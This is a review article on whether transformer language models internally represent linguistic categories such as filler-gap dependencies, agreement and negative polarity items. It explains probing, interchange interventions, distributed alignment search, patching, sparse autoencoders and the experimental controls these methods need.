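# Whether language models' internal abstractions match the categories of linguistic theory

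## The categories linguists posit, and what it would mean for a model to have them

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word of a text. Linguists describe the same texts with categories such as noun, subject, question and relative clause. These categories aren't marked on the page, so linguists infer them from which sentences speakers accept and how speakers interpret those sentences. Language models now write fluent, grammatical prose although no one gave them the categories. They may have learned the same categories during training, or they may produce similar sentences by other means.

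Researchers can look for linguistic categories more directly in models than in people, because they can read and change every number inside an openly released model. They first need to know what the categories are and what would count as finding one.

### The categories in example sentences

*Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) introduces the subject with two sentences, "I wonder what the lion ate" and "It was the gazelle that the lion ate". In both, "ate" has no object after it, and the listener supplies one from earlier in the sentence, "what" in the first and "the gazelle" in the second. Linguists call the displaced phrase a filler, the empty position a gap, and the link between them a filler-gap dependency. A gap without a filler is ungrammatical, so English speakers accept "I know what the lion devoured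 at sunrise" but reject "I know that the lion devoured at sunrise".

*What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?* (Wilcox, Levy and colleagues, 2018) describes three basic properties of the filler-gap dependency. The gap can be in many places, including subject position, object position and after a preposition. The distance between filler and gap does not matter, so "I know what your new friend from the south of France gave to Sam" is as good as the same sentence without "from the south of France". One filler normally goes with one gap, so "I know what devoured at sunrise", which has two gaps, is ungrammatical.

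Many sentence types contain such a dependency. Boguraev and colleagues study seven and pair each with a nearly identical sentence that has no gap. Two inputs that differ only in the property under study are called a minimal pair.

| Sentence type | With a gap | Matched sentence without one |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded question after "know" | I know who the man liked. | I know that the man liked him. |
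| Embedded question after "wonder" | I wonder who the man liked. | I wonder if the man liked him. |
| Main-clause question | Who did the man like? | Did the man like him? |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked was … | The boy and the man liked him. |
| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked. | It was clear that the man liked the boy. |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked was … | That the man liked it … |
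| Topicalization | Actually, the boy the man liked. | Actually, the man liked the boy. |

Some parts of a sentence can't normally contain gaps. "Stephanie explained that the investigator of the crime had questioned the driver" sounds natural, but "Which crime did Stephanie explain that the investigator of had questioned the driver?" sounds bad to most speakers. The linguist John Ross identified five such regions in 1967 and named them islands. The gap in this example comes after "of", inside a subject, so the region is called a subject island.

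Agreement is the matching of grammatical form between words. In "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies", an example from *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022), the verb "goes" agrees with its subject, "boy", rather than with the nearer plural "keys". Determiners also agree with nouns ("these books"), and reflexive pronouns with their antecedents ("the girls hurt themselves"). *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) treats all three as types of one phenomenon.

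A negative polarity item, or NPI, is a word such as "any" or "ever" that is acceptable only in certain contexts. For example, "ever" is fine in "No student has ever complained" but not in "The student has ever complained". Negation is one of several contexts that allow, or license, NPIs. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2026) uses eight, including conditionals, questions, superlatives and "only". Linguists disagree about what these contexts have in common. Ladusaw proposed in 1979 that they all permit inference from the general to the specific, as "No student ate fruit" entails "No student ate apples". But questions license "ever" and do not support that inference. Later accounts, from 1998 on, instead rank NPIs by how strict their requirements are. A researcher looking for an NPI category in a model therefore has to choose among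 several proposals for what that category is.

A part of speech is a word class such as noun or verb. "Fire" is a noun in "the fire spread" and a verb in "they fire the kiln". A semantic role is the part a participant plays in an event. The lion is the eater in both "The lion ate the gazelle" and "The gazelle was eaten by the lion", but it is the subject of only the first. A construction is a sentence pattern, sometimes with rules of its own. *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2025) discusses the example "a beautiful five days in Texas", which is good English even though "a" normally can't be used with a plural noun.

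### Why linguists posit hidden structure, and where they disagree

One reason linguists posit such categories is that the same sentences can fit more than one rule. Futrell and Mahowald illustrate this with a learner who has heard sentences like "The keys are pretty" and "I like the keys to the cabinet", but has never heard a verb separated from its subject. Everything the learner has heard could mean that a verb agrees with its subject or that it agrees with the nearest noun. The two rules differ on how to continue "The keys to the cabinet …". The first gives "are", which is what English speakers say, and the second gives "is". To state the rule that speakers follow, a linguist needs the notion of a subject, which doesn't correspond to any fixed position in the string of words.

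Economy is another reason. If the seven sentence types in the table all involve one kind of dependency, a single statement covers facts that would otherwise need seven. Boguraev and colleagues point out that there is also a case for keeping the types apart, since questions and clefts each have peculiarities the other lacks.

Linguists disagree about how much abstract structure to posit and where it comes from. McCoy (2026), in *Not-So-Strange Love*, describes the main contrast. Generative linguists hold that innate predispositions for certain formal structures guide children's learning. Usage-based linguists hold that children learn mostly from the statistics of language use, and that structure emerges from those statistics. Generative linguists want to explain the abstract rule, and they treat "cleft" as little more than a convenient name for one of its results. In construction grammar,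 a usage-based approach, speakers learn a large stock of patterns that pair a form with a meaning, and those patterns may overlap without reducing to a common rule. Functional linguists add that category membership comes in degrees. Futrell and Mahowald cite a 2021 study of a language model in which the subjects of active transitive verbs were more subject-like than the subjects of passive or intransitive ones, a gradient that functional linguists had long described for human languages.

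The schools sometimes make opposite predictions about the same sentence, as they do with subject islands. On a syntactic account, the sentence is bad because something has been displaced out of a subject, so the effect should appear in relative clauses as well as questions. On a constructional account, the effect comes from a clash in discourse function, because a question puts its displaced phrase in focus and a subject is usually background. A relative clause does not put its displaced phrase in focus, so the effect should vanish there. *Subject islands do not reduce to construction-specific discourse function* (2025) tests this with 36 sets of sentences that vary whether the displaced material comes from a subject or an object, and whether all or only part of the phrase moves. Its conclusion goes against the discourse account.

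Researchers have used language models to support both sides of this dispute. Futrell and Mahowald regard them as a proof of concept for gradient, usage-based theories, because they learn from text with no grammar built in. McCoy objects that a network can embody a generative theory too. McCoy and collaborators sampled many artificial languages from the set that one generative theory of syllable structure allows, and trained a network across them. The network could then learn a new syllable pattern from 100 examples, while a standard network needed 20,000. It could also learn languages that the theory rules out, but only with far more data, so the theory's absolute constraints had become biases in the network.

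In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), their reply to commentators, Futrell and Mahowald accept that models could have learned generative machinery. They add that fluent output is no evidence of it, and that finding the machinery inside a learner with few built-in biases would be a striking victory for the generative side. This seems right, and it is a good reason to examine models' internals, since two models could write equally good English while only one computes with anything like a filler-gap dependency.

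### How a transformer works

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and assigns each token a vector, or list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers still use in experiments, has 768 numbers per token and 12 layers in its Small version, and 1,600 numbers per token and 48 layers in its XL version.

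Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron). An attention head moves information between positions. At the position of a verb, say, it computes a weight for each earlier token, and passes a weighted mixture of information from those tokens to the verb. An MLP block works at one position at a time and transforms the information already there. Neither component overwrites the token's vector. Each adds its output to it:

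vector after a layer = vector before it + outputs of the attention heads + output of the MLP block

The running sum at each position is the residual stream. Its value for a given token at a given layer is the model's representation of that token at that layer. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's representation into a probability for every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's weights, over a very large amount of text, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability, and nothing in this procedure refers to nouns, subjects or gaps.

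A representation of 768 numbers is a point in a space of 768 dimensions. A direction is a line in that space, and a subspace is a flat region of a few dimensions. If the representations of singular subjects tend to lie toward one end of a line and those of plural subjects toward the other, that line is a candidate "number direction", meaning a direction for grammatical number.

Any account of grammar in a transformer must fit the fact that only attention moves information from one position to another. To predict a full stop after "I know who the teacher liked", the model needs attention to bring information about "who" to the position of "liked". Kumon and Yanaka traced this route in Pythia 1B, a small open model. MLP blocks in the early layers process the filler ("who" in this example) at its own position, attention heads in the middle layers carry the result to the verb, and MLP blocks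 in the later layers turn it into a prediction.

Two other kinds of model are common in this literature. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is a transformer that fills in a blank using the words on both sides of it. LSTMs are an older type of network that reads a sentence one word at a time and keeps a memory of what it has read.

### Three strengths of match

The claim that a model "has" a linguistic category can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

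The weakest claim is that the category is readable, meaning that the model's representations can be used to tell which tokens belong to it. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as singular or plural, from representations. When Lasri and colleagues trained probes on BERT, the probes removed nearly all uncertainty about the grammatical number of nouns and visible verbs at every layer. Readability alone is weak evidence that the model uses the category, though, because a representation can carry information that plays no part in the model's predictions.

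A stronger claim is that the model uses the category. To support it, researchers change the information inside the model and check whether the output changes accordingly. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, found an eight-dimensional subspace in BERT that separates singular from plural subjects, and flipped the representations to its opposite side. Before the flip, BERT chose the correct verb form in 91.7% of cases. After a flip at all positions in layer 8, it chose the wrong form in 84.6%. The flip did not affect BERT's predictions for unrelated words, but the same flip in a random eight-dimensional subspace severely disrupted them.

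The strongest claim is that the model uses one mechanism for all the cases that the theory groups together, and does not use it for other cases. Both parts need testing, because a mechanism that handled questions but not clefts would be narrower than "filler-gap dependency", and one that also handled agreement would be broader. For this reason, Boguraev and colleagues include subject-verb agreement as a control, with about the same distance between the related words, and Kumon and Yanaka include a task on capital cities.

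A category can be readable and used without having the right boundaries. Suppose researchers collect short sentences such as "The boy is" and "The boys are", and find a direction that separates singular from plural subjects. A probe along this direction is nearly always right, and when the researchers push the representation of "boys" toward the singular end, the model switches from "are" to "is". Number is therefore readable, and the model uses it. But when they make the same push in "The boys that the teacher admires", the model still predicts "are". In this longer sentence, the information that determines the verb reaches it in some other form or by some other path, which the push does not affect. Linguists treat both sentences as plain instances of subject-verb agreement, but this model handles them with two different mechanisms, which an experiment on short sentences alone would not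 reveal.

Hao and Linzen's result does not rule this out for BERT. They found their subspace using sentences with relative clauses and tested it on sentences of the same kind, so they did not test whether a subspace found using simple sentences would carry over to sentences with relative clauses.

*Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021) reports the closest measured case to the made-up one, but it examines single neurons instead of a direction. The researchers set one neuron at a time to the value it would have had if the subject had the opposite number, and measured how much the model's preference between the two verb forms changed. In GPT-2, when the verb directly followed its subject, the effect of the most influential neurons kept growing toward the top layers. When anything separated the subject and verb,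 even one adverb as in "The kids gently admire", the effect peaked in the first layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to nothing. The researchers interpret this as two mechanisms, one for adjacent words and one for separated words, a distinction that no standard theory of English agreement makes.

XLNet, a transformer whose training presents words in many different orders, had the same layer profile for all the sentence types, which suggests it has one agreement mechanism. But it appears to have several when judged by individual neurons, because the sentence types shared fewer of their most influential neurons in XLNet than in the other models. Saying that a model has "one mechanism" therefore means little without specifying the level of detail, such as layers or neurons.

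Lasri and colleagues found that BERT also keeps number for nouns and number for verbs in separate subspaces, and uses both. When they erased from nouns the number information that a verb probe had found, BERT's performance on agreement did not drop. Nor did it drop when they erased from verbs the information that a noun probe had found. A probe trained on nouns and verbs together could read number from both, but BERT does not rely on the common code this seemed to reveal.

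Which result counts as a match also depends on the theory. A generative linguist would hope to find one mechanism behind all seven filler-gap types. Seven loosely related mechanisms would suit a construction grammarian, and partial overlap that grows with the similarity between types would suit a functionalist. Futrell and Mahowald doubt that any model will show a perfect match, and they note that brains would fail such a test too. They think a category can be what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls a "real pattern" if it makes behaviour predictable, whether or not any single part of the system corresponds to it. This is a fair defence of linguistic theory, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what a particular model is computing, since a good description of the output is compatible with many different mechanisms.

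### From behavioural tests to interventions

The first experiments tested models' behaviour. *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) tested whether LSTMs choose the right verb form, and concluded that training on word prediction alone was not enough for dependencies of this kind. Later work overturned that conclusion. In results that Futrell and Mahowald present for "The key/keys to the cabinet is/are", GPT-2 gave the correct verb the higher probability for every plural subject and for 79% of singular ones, compared with a human accuracy of 85%.

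Wilcox and colleagues extended the approach to filler-gap dependencies in 2018, with sets of four sentences that cross "what" or "that" with a gap or no gap. They measured surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a word, and computed

[S(what, no gap) − S(that, no gap)] − [S(what, gap) − S(that, gap)]

A positive value means that a filler makes a gap less surprising, a filled position more surprising, or both. The two LSTMs had clearly positive values for subject, object and prepositional gaps, while a model that only counted five-word sequences scored exactly zero. The LSTMs were also sensitive to three of the four island types in the study. Test designs became stricter over time. In *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020), a model passes an item such as "The farmer near the clerks knows many people"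 only if it also gets the version with a plural subject right, so a model that always prefers the same verb form fails.

Behavioural tests examine only a model's outputs. Probes, which researchers developed from about 2016 and used widely from 2018, look for linguistic information in its internal states. Interventions, which change those states, soon followed. In 2018 Giulianelli and colleagues altered the number information inside an LSTM. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) reports an experiment in which researchers changed BERT's internal record of which words lie inside a relative clause, then tested its choice of verb in sentences like "The skater that the officers love is/are happy". The choice shifted as expected, though by Hao and Linzen's reckoning never by more than 35 percentage points. The review *Language Models as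 Models of Language* (2024) treats such studies as preliminary evidence that models represent syntactic features. More recent experiments examine the boundaries of the categories. For example, Kryvosheieva and colleagues took 67 English phenomena that linguists had sorted into 12 groups on theoretical grounds, and checked whether phenomena from the same group depend on the same parts of a model.

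## How an intervention tests for a linguistic category

Suppose a neural network adds three numbers, and someone guesses that it adds the first two and then adds the third to their sum. The network's answers can't confirm the guess, because the total is the same in any order. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to explain a test that can. An experimenter runs the network on (1, 2, 3) and on (4, 5, 6), then copies the internal state from the place where the network supposedly keeps the first sum in the second run into the same place in the first. If the guess is right, the first run now gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, which is wrong for both inputs. An answer of 15 would suggest that the place holds the total of all three numbers.

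This operation is called an interchange intervention. The base is the input whose run the researchers alter, here (1, 2, 3), and the source is the input that supplies the replacement. To test a hypothesis, researchers write it as a small causal model, look for the part of the network that corresponds to each variable, and use interchange interventions to check that each part behaves as its variable does. Tests for grammatical categories follow the same steps.

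### A filler-gap test, step by step

Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, write the filler-gap hypothesis as a causal model with one variable, FILLER_PRESENT, which is either 0 or 1. The filler slot sets the variable, the variable determines whether a gap is coming, and that determines the next word:

"who" or "that" → FILLER_PRESENT → gap expected or not → "." or "him"

A model that works this way predicts a full stop after "I know who the man liked" and an object such as "him" after "I know that the man liked". The hypothesis requires only that some part of the internal state holds the value of the variable and that the prediction of the next word depends on that part. It does not specify how the network recognises a filler.

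The next step is to build minimal pairs. For an interchange, these are usually two grammatical beginnings with different correct continuations, so that each value of the variable has a known consequence. Behavioural tests, by contrast, often compare a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one. Researchers generate many pairs from templates with a fixed series of slots (here prefix, filler, article, noun and verb), which they fill from word lists, changing only the filler between the two members of a pair. For each construction, Boguraev and colleagues sampled 200 training sentences and added the partner of each, then tested on 400 other sentences. The slots also keep the two sentences aligned, so that the state at "man" in one replaces the state at "man" in the other.

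The researchers then choose a layer and a slot. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) explains that the residual stream is a good place to look because information about the filler has to be in the residual stream of at least one token at every layer, or it can't reach the output. Repeating the test at every layer and slot maps the information's route from the filler to the verb. For "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed any", the paper's map of Pythia 1B places the information about negation at "that" in the early layers, at "has" in the middle ones and at "landed" in the later ones.

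For each pair, the program runs the source sentence and saves its representation at the chosen layer and slot. It runs the base sentence once unchanged, then runs it again, swapping in values from the saved representation at the same layer and slot, and records the new probabilities of "." and "him". Swapping the whole representation would prove little. At the filler slot of the lowest layer, this is equivalent to typing "who" in place of "that", and the model then predicts a full stop, as expected. The experiment is informative when only a small part of the representation is swapped.

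### Exchanging a single direction

That small part may be spread across several neurons, each of which is one number in the representation. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this with a tiny network that receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and answers "true" only if both are 1. Its first layer mixes the inputs as a 20-degree rotation would, so each of its two neurons carries some of both. If the first neuron held only the first input, copying its value from the source (1, 1) into the base (0, 1) would change the answer to "true". Instead the output is −0.26, and only values above zero count as "true". If the researchers undo the rotation, make the exchange, and then rotate back, every exchange has the predicted effect. The network therefore keeps its two inputs separate, but along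 directions that each combine both neurons.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which the same paper introduced, learns the right rotation from data. Studies of syntax mostly use its simplest version, which exchanges a single direction:

new state = b + ((s·a) − (b·a)) a

In this formula, b and s are the representations of the base and the source at the chosen layer and slot, and a is a direction of length 1. The product s·a, which multiplies s and a entry by entry and adds the results, is the source's position along a. The formula replaces the base's position along a with the source's and leaves the rest of the base's representation unchanged.

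With only two numbers per representation, let b = (1, 2), s = (3, 0) and a = (0.6, 0.8). Then:

- s·a = 3 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 1.8
- b·a = 1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.2
- new state = (1, 2) + (1.8 − 2.2) × (0.6, 0.8) = (1, 2) − (0.24, 0.32) = (0.76, 1.68)

The new state lies at 1.8 along a, like the source, and at −0.4 along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6), like the base. Both neurons' values have changed, but neither matches its value in the source. In GPT-2 Small, the same exchange would set the position along one direction and preserve it along the 767 perpendicular ones.

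The direction a starts out random, and training improves it while the model's weights stay frozen. For each pair, the program makes the exchange and records the probability that the model gives to the source's word. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is 2.30 if the full stop gets a probability of 0.10, and 0.69 if it gets 0.50. Gradient descent then adjusts the direction slightly to lower the loss. Training is short, often 100 steps of four examples each, but every layer and slot needs its own direction. For one model size, Boguraev and colleagues took about 12 hours for training and about 250 for evaluation, using two graphics processors.

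Unlike a probe, DAS searches for a direction that changes the model's predictions, so a successful exchange is evidence that the model uses that direction, provided the controls give the expected results.

### Measuring the effect

Most of these studies report the log-odds effect, or ODDS, in the form that Arora and colleagues gave it:

ODDS = ln [ (p(base word) / p(source word)) × (p*(source word) / p*(base word)) ]

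Here p is the model's probability for a given next word of the base sentence without the exchange, and p* is the probability with it. Suppose that after "I know that the man liked" the model gives "him" a probability of 0.60 and the full stop 0.10, and that the exchange changes these to 0.05 and 0.50. The score is then ln[(0.60 / 0.10) × (0.50 / 0.05)] = ln(6 × 10), or about 4.1. The odds have gone from six to one for "him" to ten to one for the full stop. A score of zero means the exchange had no effect on the odds.

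As a rough guide, Desai and Nair treat scores near 0 as no effect, 3 to 6 as emerging or moderate, and above 8 as strong. The score measures how far the odds moved, so it can be high even if the prediction stays the same. If "him" falls from 0.90 to 0.60 while the full stop rises from 0.0001 to 0.10, the score is 7.3, but the model still prefers "him". An older measure, interchange intervention accuracy, is how often the altered network gives the answer that the causal model predicts. By that measure, the exchange failed. Having both numbers would be useful.

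An experiment gives one average score for each combination of layer and slot. To summarise a slot, Boguraev and colleagues take its highest score over all layers, which they call MAX ODDS. They want to find where the model stores the feature, and layers that don't store it would dilute an average. But the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high, so it means little without a control scored the same way. Arora and colleagues instead take the best slot in each layer and average over layers, so the two groups' scores aren't directly comparable.

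Finally, Boguraev and colleagues divide a direction's effect on each construction by its effect on the construction it was trained on. Suppose a direction learned from embedded questions scores 8 on new embedded questions and 6 on clefts. Its normalised effect on clefts is then 0.75. This lets them compare directions that differ in overall strength, but it also hides weak effects, since a direction that scored 2 and 1.5 would get 0.75 as well.

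### From one construction to several

A test within one construction can't show whether a direction represents "there is a filler" or "the word was *who*". Geiger and colleagues ran into this problem with a model that judges whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". They found a part of the representation that behaved perfectly as a variable for entailment, but closer examination showed that it held the separate identities of the two words.

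Other constructions help separate these possibilities. The cleft "It was the boy that the man liked" has a filler but no "who", so a direction that depends on the word "who" should fail there. The simplest design is to learn a direction from one construction and test it on another without further training. For example, Boguraev and Mahowald (2026), in *Causal Drawbridges*, learn directions from plain embedded questions like "I saw what she got" and apply them to sentences with a coordinated phrase, like "I saw what she went back and got". With seven constructions, every ordered pair gives a transfer score, and the score from questions to clefts may differ from the score from clefts to questions.

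If transfer is strong, the same direction works in both constructions. Weak transfer is harder to interpret. The constructions may have separate mechanisms, or they may share one that training failed to find because a direction specific to the first construction lowered the loss faster. The researchers reduce the second risk with a leave-one-out design, training on six constructions together and testing on the seventh, so that a direction that works for only one of the six is no longer enough. However, success might come entirely from whichever of the six is most similar to the seventh, and checking for this requires the pairwise scores.

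In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) apply the same design to languages instead of constructions. For example, they train an intervention on English agreement and test it on Italian. They also point out that DAS in general doesn't reveal the whole mechanism. English number has two values, while Arabic has a third, the dual, for exactly two things. If an English number direction worked poorly in Arabic, the dual might be the reason, but the result wouldn't show that.

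### CausalGym and the choice of DAS

DAS became the usual method for this work after February 2024, when Arora and colleagues released the CausalGym benchmark. It has 29 tasks, 28 of them adapted from an earlier collection of behavioural tests, and the researchers ran it on Pythia models from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared seven ways of choosing the direction a, always with the same exchange formula, 400 training examples and 100 test examples. For each method they also computed selectivity, which is the effect on the real task minus the effect on a version with arbitrary answers. In the gender agreement task, for instance, they replaced "he" with "dog" and "she" with "give", and trained again. These are the averages for Pythia 1B:

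| How the method chooses the direction | ODDS | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 10.74 | 3.34 |
| Linear probe | 3.66 | 4.24 |
| Difference between the two classes' averages | 3.17 | 3.09 |
| Line joining the centres of two automatic clusters | 2.13 | 1.85 |
| Direction of greatest variation | 2.07 | 1.78 |
| Linear discriminant analysis (difference between averages, adjusted for spread) | 0.29 | 0.36 |
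| Random | 0.03 | 0.04 |

DAS had nearly three times the effect of the next best method, and Boguraev and colleagues gave this as a reason for adopting it. But DAS, the only one of the seven methods whose training uses the model's output, also did well on the arbitrary answers. The figures imply an average effect of at least 7.4 there, which is above the moderate range in Desai and Nair's guide. The probe had higher selectivity than DAS. (Its selectivity can exceed its raw effect because its exchanges sometimes moved the arbitrary answers the wrong way.) A high DAS score alone therefore shows that some direction can steer the model, but showing that the direction is specific to grammar requires a comparison.

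### Three other routes

Activation patching replaces the complete output of one component, such as an attention head or an MLP block, with that component's output on the source input. (Some papers use the term for interchange interventions in general.) The method doesn't require learning a direction, so there is no training set to overfit. Kumon and Yanaka prefer activation patching because the residual stream mixes the contributions of all components. Two constructions could use different attention heads and still leave similar representations in the residual stream, so swapping those representations would miss the difference.

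Researchers can use patching to test whether constructions share a mechanism by scoring every component on every construction and comparing the scores. If questions and clefts share a mechanism, the same few heads should score high for both. Patching can therefore identify the components involved, which a direction in the residual stream can't. But it replaces a component's entire output, so a head that matters for two constructions may be passing on different information in each. It can also miss a function that several components perform redundantly, since replacing one leaves the others in place. As a further check, Kumon and Yanaka multiply the outputs of the heads they found by a constant and measure whether this changes the model's preference for grammatical sentences on a separate benchmark.

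The ODDS formula also had to be adjusted for negative polarity items. Both "any" and "some" are possible after "No student has liked", so the odds between them depend partly on how common "some" is. The adjusted formula uses only the probability of "any", in both the sentence that licenses it and the one that doesn't, with the exchange made in both directions. For filler-gap sentences, the two formulas give the same average if each pair appears twice, once with each member as the base, because the same eight probabilities then enter both sums.

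The unit overlap method starts without an intervention. A unit is one of the numbers in the residual stream at one layer, so GPT-2 XL has 48 × 1,600 = 76,800 units. For each phenomenon, Kryvosheieva and colleagues run a model on 1,000 grammatical sentences and their ungrammatical counterparts, and record the size of every unit's value at the last token. A t-test ranks the units by how reliably this size is larger for the grammatical sentences, and the top 1% become the units for that phenomenon. The researchers then test for sharing by counting the units two phenomena have in common. Counting takes little enough compute to cover all 2,211 pairs of their 67 phenomena in seven models.

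The selection of units is fairly stable. When the researchers split the sentences for one phenomenon in half and ranked the units separately, the two lists shared between 63% and 95% of their units, compared with about 1% when they randomly labelled grammatical sentences as "ungrammatical". Setting the selected units to zero reduced accuracy at telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for the same number of random units. The average drop ranged from 0.8 points in DeepSeek's model to 20.9 in Google's Gemma, so the units' causal role is well supported in some models and doubtful in others.

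The overlap is a correlation, as the researchers acknowledge, and it depends on counting individual units. A model could use the perpendicular directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) for two unrelated categories without interference, but a count of shared units would show complete overlap because both directions involve the same two units. The method also finds units that respond to grammatical errors, which may differ from the units that handle the same phenomenon in correct sentences.

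Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features avoid the dependence on individual units, and they don't require researchers to name the category in advance. An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite each representation x as a sum of a few directions from a large stock:

x = constant + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + error

Each v is a direction, or feature, and each f is how strongly that feature is active. On any given token, f is zero for most features. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, trained SAEs on the middle layer of two 8-billion-parameter models. To find the features for a concept such as plural number, they estimated each feature's effect on the output by multiplying the change in its activation between two inputs by the slope of the output with respect to that activation. This approximation, called attribution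 patching, scores all features at once, whereas exact patching needs a separate run for each.

For every concept and language, the researchers kept the 32 features with the largest effects. To test whether languages share features, they compared the lists for pairs of languages, then ablated (switched off) the features the languages had in common and measured what stopped working. Both tests measured the output of a probe for the concept, so the ablation shows which features the probe needs, but not that the model needs them to choose its next word. To test that, the researchers set features to unusually high or low values during translation and looked for the corresponding change in the translated sentence, such as a plural in place of a singular. Researchers can also read the passages in which a feature is active and judge whether it fits the concept, which is harder with a direction from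 DAS. But they can only find what the SAE has learned to separate, and they can't see anything left in its error term.

### Controls

A high score can have causes other than the category under study, and each control tests for one of them. The examples in the table use a direction learned from "I know who/that the man liked", except in the last row.

| Control | Example | What a sound result looks like | Explanation it tests for |
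|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated phenomenon | "The boy/boys that the man liked" → "is"/"are" | Little or no effect | The direction affects any link over a similar distance |
| Same output words without the structure | "Last night some man ran" → "."; "Yesterday that boy liked" → "him" | Little or no effect | The direction merely raises "." and lowers "him" |
| Random labels | The original sentences → "dog"/"run" | Little or no effect | The method can tie two inputs to any two words |
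| New vocabulary and templates | The same construction with nouns, verbs and a layout absent from training | Effect persists | The direction depends on the training sentences |
| New grammatical labels | Agreement trained on "is"/"are" and tested on "was"/"were" | Effect persists | The direction depends on particular output words |

A control that uses an unrelated phenomenon is weak evidence by itself, because a direction trained to make a full stop more likely is unlikely to affect the choice between "is" and "are", whether or not it has anything to do with fillers. Kumon and Yanaka's capital-city task has the same weakness. For this reason Boguraev and colleagues add sentences in which an intransitive verb like "ran" should be followed by a full stop and a transitive verb like "liked" by an object. This control is most informative at the verb, because in the earlier slots the paired sentences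 differ only in arbitrary words, and an exchange there should have little average effect whatever the direction does.

Researchers use random labels in two different tests. Arora and colleagues train a new direction on the arbitrary words to measure how well the method can force the model to produce them. In the multilingual study, Boguraev and colleagues apply the grammatical direction to sentences with arbitrary labels to test whether it disturbs unrelated words. A method could pass the second test and fail the first. Boguraev and Mahowald use a variant of the first test, in which they train a second direction on the same pairs with the labels flipped and subtract its effect.

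A test on new vocabulary has to change both the input words and the output words. Boguraev and colleagues test their directions across animacy, going from "who" to "what", but Kumon and Yanaka object that some of the output words stay the same. Their own out-of-distribution test set has a separate word list and a second template for each construction. New labels aren't always available. The multilingual study, for example, found none for pronoun gender that worked across its languages.

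None of these studies includes all the controls in the table. The 2025 filler-gap study includes the first two, the multilingual study includes unrelated phenomena and both kinds of label control, and Kumon and Yanaka include an unrelated task and new vocabulary.

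## When a positive result misleads

A test can pass several of these controls and still detect a category that the model does not use. Researchers first ran into this problem with probes. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks, in which a probe learns arbitrary labels for words instead of linguistic ones. If a probe learns both equally well, its accuracy may reflect only its capacity to memorise. Control tasks made probe results easier to trust, but they do not show whether the model uses the information that a probe finds in its internal states.

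### Readable structure and actual behaviour

*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) approached that question by comparing 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters, 21 of them next-word predictors like GPT-2. If models rely on the sentence structure that probes recover, those whose structure is easier to recover should also be better at grammar.

The structure is a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", the tree links "prints" to "aggravate". The researchers trained three kinds of probe on about 40,000 sentences. Two learn to predict how many links separate any two words, and the third predicts which word each word depends on. A probe's score is the share of links it gets right. They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs, in which a model is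 right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability.

The table shows adjusted R², which is roughly the share of the variation in BLiMP accuracy across models that a probe's score accounts for. A value near or below zero means the score accounts for none of it.

| BLiMP sentences | Distance probe | Distance probe, second version | Head-word probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.05 | 0.04 | −0.03 |
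| Subject-verb agreement | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Filler-gap dependencies | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Agreement of reflexive pronouns | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.01 |

Only the two values above 0.2 are statistically significant, and a fourth probe makes even those doubtful. The researchers trained it to predict how similar two words of the same part of speech are in GloVe, an older set of word vectors that ignores context. This task involves no syntax, yet the probe's score explained 0.30 of the variation in accuracy on irregular word forms. A probe's score can therefore correlate with accuracy on one of BLiMP's 13 phenomena even when the probe's task involves no syntax.

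These results don't show that the models ignore sentence structure. The models' overall accuracies are fairly similar, so there is little variation for a probe's score to predict, and most links in a tree are irrelevant to a given minimal pair. To address the second problem, Agarwal and colleagues took four difficult sets of pairs and looked only at the link that mattered, such as the one between "prints" and "aggravate". In three of the four sets, for most models, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong in only 40% to 60% of cases, about as often as two unrelated coin tosses would agree.

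Even so, comparing the 32 models can't prove that a model doesn't use the information, since the researchers changed nothing inside the models. The BERT experiment by Lasri and colleagues is stronger evidence on that point, because erasing number information that a probe could read left the model's agreement intact. The comparison does show that a good probe score gives little reason to expect good grammar.

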